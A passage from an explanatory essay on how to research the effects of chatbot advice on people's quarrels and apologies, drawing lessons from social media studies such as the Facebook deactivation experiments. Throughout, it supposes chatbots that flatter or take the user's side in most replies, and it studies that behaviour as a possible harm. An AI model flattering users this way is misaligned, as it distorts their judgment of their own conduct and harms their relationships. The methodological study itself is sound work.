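Randomly assigning the chatbot's style avoids most of this, provided researchers compare the full groups as assigned. Adjusting for quarrels that happen during the trial can bring the problem back.

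### Conflicts that would have eased anyway

People probably start asking for advice when a conflict is at its worst. Most conflicts then ease somewhat, with or without a chatbot, so a before-and-after comparison would make the advice look helpful even if it had no effect. This is *regression to the mean*, described earlier for moral ratings.

Such a recovery can be large, as it was in the Job Corps data. Semenova studied people who would have had jobs with or without the programme. Without training, their wages would have grown by about 15% between weeks 104 and 208. With training, growth was somewhere between 4% and 26%. A researcher who studied only trainees could have credited the programme with a rise that would have happened anyway.

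Blame could change just as much. Suppose stable differences between people explain 30% of the variation in self-blame, as in the earlier calculation for a trial. If researchers recruit people whose self-blame is 20 points above average this week, those people will score only about 6 points above average for their next quarrel, a fall of 14 points without any advice. Researchers could wrongly attribute that fall to flattery.

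Researchers could solve this by recruiting people in the middle of a conflict and randomly assigning some of them a chatbot, so that both groups recover at the same natural rate. In a panel, they would have to compare new chatbot users with people who had an equally bad quarrel that week but didn't use a chatbot. Several surveys before anyone starts using a chatbot would show what is normal for each person.

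### Guessing the purpose and answering the same questions

Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. After 20 weekly surveys about apologies, Hanna will have a good idea of what interests the researchers. If everyone exaggerates equally, the comparison between groups is still valid. But someone whose chatbot obviously flatters her may guess more than someone with a neutral one, and she may report extra apologies to show that the flattery hasn't affected her.

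People who give up AI know which group they are in, so they may report what they think the researchers expect. Such demand effects may explain why participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues later reported a drop in use that the ChatGPT records didn't confirm.

Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by mixing in questions about sleep, work and money, and can ask at the end what people thought the study was about. To measure how easily expectations influence the results, they can tell some randomly chosen participants that they expect people to apologise more, tell others that they expect people to apologise less, and compare the two groups' answers. Paul's reports are a further check, because he needn't know which chatbot his sister has.

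*Panel conditioning* is a change in people's answers or behaviour caused by taking part in earlier surveys. It is the long-term version of reactivity in diary studies. In *Tailored to you*, people rated sharing intimate information with AI an average of 0.74 points more acceptable after five days than before, but either the chatbot or the repeated questions could have caused the change.

A group without a chatbot isolates the chatbot's effect only if it answers the same questions as the chatbot groups. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group without a chatbot answered far fewer, so comparing it with the chatbot groups mixes the effect of the chatbot with the effect of answering questions for three weeks. Comparing the chatbot groups with each other avoids this problem.

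Researchers could compare newcomers with the original participants over six months, as in the repeated diaries described earlier. But the original participants who remain may differ from those who dropped out, so researchers would have to correct for dropout first.

### Other advisers, including Paul's chatbot

Hanna's husband, a therapist or a second chatbot may influence her as much as the chatbot under study. In a panel, these other influences are ordinary confounders. If she starts therapy in April, she may use the chatbot less and also become more willing to see her own part in a quarrel. Researchers could then mistakenly conclude that using the chatbot less had made her fairer. Asking participants each month whom they consult would let researchers include therapy in the weights described above.

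In a trial, random assignment spreads people with therapists or candid husbands evenly across the groups at the start. If the groups later differ in therapy or in how candid the husbands are, the advice may have caused the difference. For example, if the affirming chatbot leads people to cancel therapy, the lost sessions are part of its effect, and adjusting for therapy would hide that part. *Tailored to you* reports that its results held after controlling for people's use of other AI systems. This is a useful check, but the adjusted estimate shouldn't replace the main one, because the assigned chatbot may also change how much people use other systems.

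Paul may also be asking a chatbot about Hanna. Suppose each of them apologises after 50% of quarrels when given neutral advice and 40% when given affirming advice, regardless of what the other does. If both get neutral advice, 25% of quarrels end without an apology from either side. This rises to 30% if only Hanna's chatbot affirms her and to 36% if both chatbots do. A trial that changed only Hanna's chatbot would therefore find an increase of 5 percentage points, but the increase would be 11 points if affirming chatbots became normal for everyone.

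The effect could be even larger because people respond to each other. If Paul's chatbot has told him that Hanna is selfish, he may reject her apology, and she may not offer the next one. Or his chatbot might help him write a kind message that makes her reconsider, whatever her own chatbot has told her.

At a minimum, researchers should ask both people whether they have discussed the quarrel with AI. A better design would recruit pairs and randomly assign affirming advice to both people, one of them or neither. The pairs in which only one person received it would also show how the advice affects the other person, whom most studies leave out. Researchers would need to treat each pair as a single case when calculating sample size, since two people reporting on the same quarrels provide less information than two strangers. They would also need to follow up both people when either drops out, because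 the one who stays may be the only person who can say whether the other ever apologised.

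## What did long-term research on social media learn?

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbot advice, and much of what they learned is about how to do the research. People report their own use inaccurately, and surveys can lead to the wrong conclusion even when they follow the same people for years. In the largest experiments, giving up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks improved mood only slightly, but researchers still dispute whether years of use by a whole generation do more harm. These studies measured mood, stress and political attitudes rather than blame or apologies, so their numbers don't apply to Hanna's quarrels with Paul. But studies of AI advice could easily make the same mistakes.

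### How well people report their own use

Many studies ask people how much time they spend on their phones or on social media. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, collected research that compared such answers with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons with a total of 52,007 participants, the answers and the logs correlated at only 0.38. In a separate set of 49 comparisons, the average answer was within 5% of the logged average in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated with the logs even more weakly, at 0.25.

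Random errors of this size hide effects. Suppose the true correlation between the number of affirming conversations and self-blame is −0.20. If people report those conversations as inaccurately as they report media use, a survey would find roughly:

−0.20 × 0.38 = −0.08

Researchers would then need about 1,350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the link, instead of 190.

Errors in self-reported use can create a false effect if they aren't random. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of people's reports depended on their well-being. Suppose everyone talks to a chatbot about quarrels four times a month, but people who feel guilty remember six conversations and the others remember three. A survey would link chatbot use to guilt, even though everyone used the chatbot equally often.

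Parry and colleagues recommend logs in almost all cases, but warn that some tracking tools count background activity as use. Hanna may remember her Sunday conversations better than people remember checking their phones, because frequent habits are especially hard to recall. An accurate log of minutes still wouldn't show how far the replies took her side.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

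Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, analysed eight yearly rounds of a British survey of 12,672 people aged 10 to 15. Adolescents who used social media more than others were less satisfied with their lives, with a typical correlation of −0.13. The researchers then used the newer panel model described earlier to compare each adolescent's use with their own usual level. For each standard deviation of use above that level, satisfaction a year later was typically only 0.05 standard deviations lower. The effect of satisfaction on later use was smaller still (−0.02).

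The gap between −0.13 and −0.05 may exaggerate the difference, because −0.13 describes a single point in time and −0.05 describes an effect a year later. A short-lived effect would have faded by then, and Orben and colleagues acknowledge that a year may be the wrong interval. They call −0.05 trivial, though it would fall between small and medium under the guidelines by Orth, Meier and colleagues.

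Studies that follow the same people over time can still get an effect wrong. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, using surveys and a randomised experiment with the same participants. They estimated social media's effect on mood from the surveys alone, both by comparing people with one another and by tracking changes within each person. Both methods gave errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. A panel study of AI advice could likewise suggest that the advice makes people readier to apologise when it makes them less ready.

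### Thousands of ways to analyse one survey

Researchers with a large survey must choose which questions to use, whether to analyse boys and girls together, how to treat missing answers and what to adjust for. Orben and colleagues ran 2,268 combinations of these choices, an approach called *specification curve analysis*. Only 16% of the statistically significant results came from boys' data. Fewer than half of the effects were significant in the models that followed the best statistical practice. Two researchers could therefore have used defensible methods on the same survey, with one reporting harm and the other no effect.

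The difference between boys and girls is uncertain. The confidence intervals for boys and girls overlapped, so finding more statistically significant results among girls doesn't prove that social media affects them more.

Researchers studying blame would have just as many choices. With four measures of blame, three measures of exposure, three intervals between surveys and two sets of adjustments, they could run 72 analyses. Even if the advice had no effect, three or four of these would be statistically significant on average. The researchers could preregister one main analysis and also publish all 72 to show how much the result depends on their choices. But the typical result would be a poor summary if many of the analyses relied on bad measures. An analysis based on the text of people's chats should count more than one based on what they remember of them.

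### People who feel better and people who feel worse

An average near zero can hide benefits for some people and harm to others. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week how happy they felt and what they had done on social media in the past hour. On average, the teenagers were no happier or unhappier after reading or watching what others posted. But 46% tended to feel better afterward, 44% felt about the same and 10% felt worse.

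These percentages are rough. Each teenager supplied about 35 reports, and Beyens and colleagues counted a correlation beyond 0.10 in either direction as a difference. With that many reports, more than half of people would pass the threshold by chance if researchers simply calculated each person's correlation. Beyens and colleagues used a statistical model that reduces this problem and found good evidence that the teenagers differed, but it is still hard to say which teenagers belonged in which group.

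A longer study had much more negative results. Researchers paid 479 people aged 14 to 18 in the Netherlands to answer questions every day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health*. From 44,211 diary entries over 100 days, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* that social media had consistently negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends for 60% of participants. Another 13.6% experienced both harms and benefits.

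The choice of platforms may explain part of the contrast. In the longer study, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. In the earlier study, all 63 teenagers reported on WhatsApp and most reported on Snapchat, but the researchers didn't ask about TikTok. Treating "AI advice" as one category could be just as misleading if one chatbot flatters people and another questions them.

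Researchers will find it harder to measure how advice changes one person's sense of blame. A teenager can report on social media six times a day, but Hanna may have one quarrel a week. Suppose her self-blame typically varies by 20 points from one quarrel to the next. To estimate the advice's effect on her to within 10 points, researchers would need about 60 quarrels, half of them discussed with the chatbot. That would take more than a year, and a shorter study could only compare groups of people.

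### Whether the effect grows over a month

*From days to months* (Siebers et al., 2025) studied the link between social media use and stress over 100 days, looking at longer and longer periods. The sample size and number of diary entries were the same as in the study by van der Wal and colleagues, so the two sets of results are probably not independent.

| Period | Link between use and stress | Adolescents with more stress when they used social media more |
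|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.03 | 37% |
| Week | 0.05 | 46% |
| Two weeks | 0.07 | 59% |
| Month | 0.13 | 73% |

Siebers et al. interpret this as an effect that accumulates. If they are right, a short study of AI advice could miss most of the harm. But the same pattern can arise without any effect. Suppose a fifth of the daily variation in both use and stress depends on what kind of month it is, for example whether there are exams, and the rest depends on the day. The monthly parts correlate at 0.15 and the daily parts not at all. The correlation over single days is then 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Averaging over 30 days removes most of the daily variation, so the correlation rises:

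0.03 / (0.20 + 0.80 / 30) = 0.13

Exams would have caused both the stress and the extra scrolling in those months. The monthly figures also use little data from each person, since 100 days contain only three full months.

A bad month with her father could lead Hanna both to talk to the chatbot more and to blame Paul more, so a test of whether the advice's effects build up over time also needs random assignment.

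### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott and colleagues ran their deactivation experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. A subset also let the researchers track which apps they used.

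| Effect of deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations better | 0.041 standard deviations better |
| Time on the platform | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No detectable change |

Either improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested.

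*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and pools its result with earlier ones, giving an effect of 0.05. Seven earlier experiments, with between 130 and 1,955 people, had given a larger average effect of 0.11. The largest single estimate, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people. Small experiments can produce large estimates by chance, so the first trials of AI advice and apologies may show larger effects than later ones.

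The tracking data also showed that people who deactivated Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who deactivated Instagram spent all of it on other apps. An earlier deactivation experiment, which relied on self-reports, had suggested a larger shift to offline life. The later results therefore mainly show how Facebook and Instagram compare with other apps. Similarly, if researchers took away Hanna's chatbot, she might talk to her husband or post about Paul on r/AmITheAsshole instead.

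Few people agreed to leave the platforms. Meta, which owns both, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but only 0.2% of them were in the main analysis. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users, but the two groups may still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. A study that pays people $150 to give up their chatbot may likewise attract those who rely on it least.

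### When one person leaves and when everyone does

An experiment in which individuals quit Facebook can't measure the effects of a whole group quitting, because each participant's friends still use it. A participant may miss their invitations, which would make quitting look worse than it would be if everyone quit and made plans another way. She may also still hear about posts that upset her friends, so part of the platform's influence remains.

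In 2010, Facebook showed 61 million users messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages led about 60,000 additional people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Researchers who counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied what happened when Facebook reached whole communities by comparing US colleges that got access at different times in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues report that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the deactivation experiment would suggest. The effect may have been larger because everyone joined at once, but the students were also younger than most participants in the deactivation experiment, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

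Affirming advice could also affect people who never receive it. If enough people hear that a forgotten promise needs no apology, their friends may stop expecting one. To detect this wider change, researchers would have to assign chatbots to whole communities rather than to pairs such as Hanna and Paul. For example, they could give all students at some universities a neutral chatbot and all students at others an affirming one.

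This requires many more people, because students at one university resemble one another. If 1% of the variation in apologies lies between universities and 500 students take part at each, the required sample is about six times larger:

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 6

To detect a d of 0.1, researchers would need about 9,600 students per group instead of 1,600, or at least 19 universities in each.

### Three months with fewer like-minded posts

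The experiment most similar to reducing a chatbot's flattery also took place around the 2020 election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed 23,377 users. For three months, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% for the control group.

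The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Participants reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. If Hanna's chatbot became less flattering, she might likewise pay more attention to the few replies that took her side.

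This result is some evidence that showing people fewer like-minded posts does not quickly make them more moderate. But political content made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, and people also get political information from television and friends. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them for ethical reasons, but they point out that an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good. Similarly, if a trial made chatbots less flattering and found no benefit, that would not show that months of flattery had been harmless.

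The experiment also couldn't measure the effects that years of Facebook use had already had on participants. Results did not detectably differ by how long people had been members, which is weak evidence against a large effect building up over time.

### Depending on the company

Researchers needed Meta's cooperation for these experiments. The company placed the invitations, switched off accounts, changed what people saw and estimated their political leanings with its own software. To protect their independence, the researchers took no pay from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication.

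These terms couldn't prevent faults in the company's systems. On 2 November and on election day, 3 November, a technical problem briefly exposed the treatment group to more like-minded posts. Nyhan and colleagues reported the problem, but outside researchers may not notice such a fault unless the company tells them.

In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues raised a broader objection to a related experiment, which had replaced Facebook's usual feed with posts in chronological order. They argued that Meta's emergency changes around the election had reduced misinformation in the usual feed. Participants were randomly assigned to a feed, so the comparison was still fair for that period, but the results may not apply to ordinary times.

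The same thing could happen in a trial that compares an ordinary chatbot with a neutral one. Suppose the ordinary chatbot affirms users in 80% of replies and the neutral one in 30%. If an update lowers the ordinary chatbot's rate to 55%, the difference in affirmation between the groups falls by half. Researchers who didn't know about the update could conclude that affirmation has little effect.

A contract should therefore require the company to report every change to either chatbot. Researchers could also run an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Only they could then change the model, but participants might find it less useful than the product they normally use.

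### What counts as consent

In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported that Facebook had shown 689,003 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week to see whether their own posts changed. The researchers relied on the general terms people accept when they join Facebook. Many critics objected that this was not informed consent.

Nyhan and colleagues asked participants for consent and let them withdraw during the experiment. They also had a rule for stopping it before the election if people's welfare changed much more than expected. A trial of AI advice should have at least these protections.

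A company that releases a more flattering chatbot to randomly chosen users is also experimenting on their relationships, even if it calls this a product test. Outside researchers who study the results afterwards did not expose anyone to the chatbot, but they would still need users' permission to link their chats to survey answers about quarrels.

### The case for larger harms

Some researchers think social media has done far more damage than these experiments suggest. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Allcott and colleagues cite, argues that it is a major cause of mental illness among teenage girls. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations. Five extra weeks without Instagram improved this age group's emotional state by about 17% of that amount. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rise Instagram caused,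 because one adult taking a short break from Instagram is very different from a whole generation growing up with it.

Haidt's side can also cite the finding that deactivating Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations. But this analysis was exploratory, and the differences between the age and gender groups were just short of statistical significance. Deactivating Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger people.

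Studies that follow children for years give further support. HealthDay's *Higher social media use tied to subsequent depressive symptoms in youth* (2025) describes research by Nagata and colleagues on 11,876 children who were 9 or 10 at the start. Children whose social media use rose tended to have more depressive symptoms later, even after the researchers accounted for stable differences between children. This is still weaker than evidence from an experiment, as the wrong signs in the data from Allcott and colleagues show.

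The experiments are good evidence that a few weeks without social media help adults only a little on average. They can't show what happens to children over ten years. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for studies of new users, but new users were already scarce in 2020, when 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month. Researchers on AI advice can still study new users, because most adults have not yet asked a chatbot about a personal matter.

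### How advice about a quarrel differs

People write Facebook posts for many readers, but Hanna's chatbot writes to her alone, and only about her quarrel with her brother. Its advice could therefore affect her more than a political post in a feed of unrelated posts would. The advice is also harder to standardise, because researchers can show 1,000 people the same post but can't give the same reply to 1,000 people with different quarrels. They can only set the chatbot's instructions and check what it wrote.

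Conversations with a chatbot are also private. If Hanna complained about Paul on Facebook, a cousin might defend him, or Paul might see the post and answer. Nobody can correct what she tells the chatbot unless she mentions it to someone. The effects on other people may be concentrated in a few close relationships instead of spreading through a large network. The indirect effect in the voting experiment was also limited to close friends.

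Mood is also a poor measure of whether advice about a quarrel has helped. In the deactivation experiments, feeling happier counted as a benefit. But Hanna could feel worse after giving up a flattering chatbot because she had begun to see her own part in the quarrels, and she might treat Paul better as a result.
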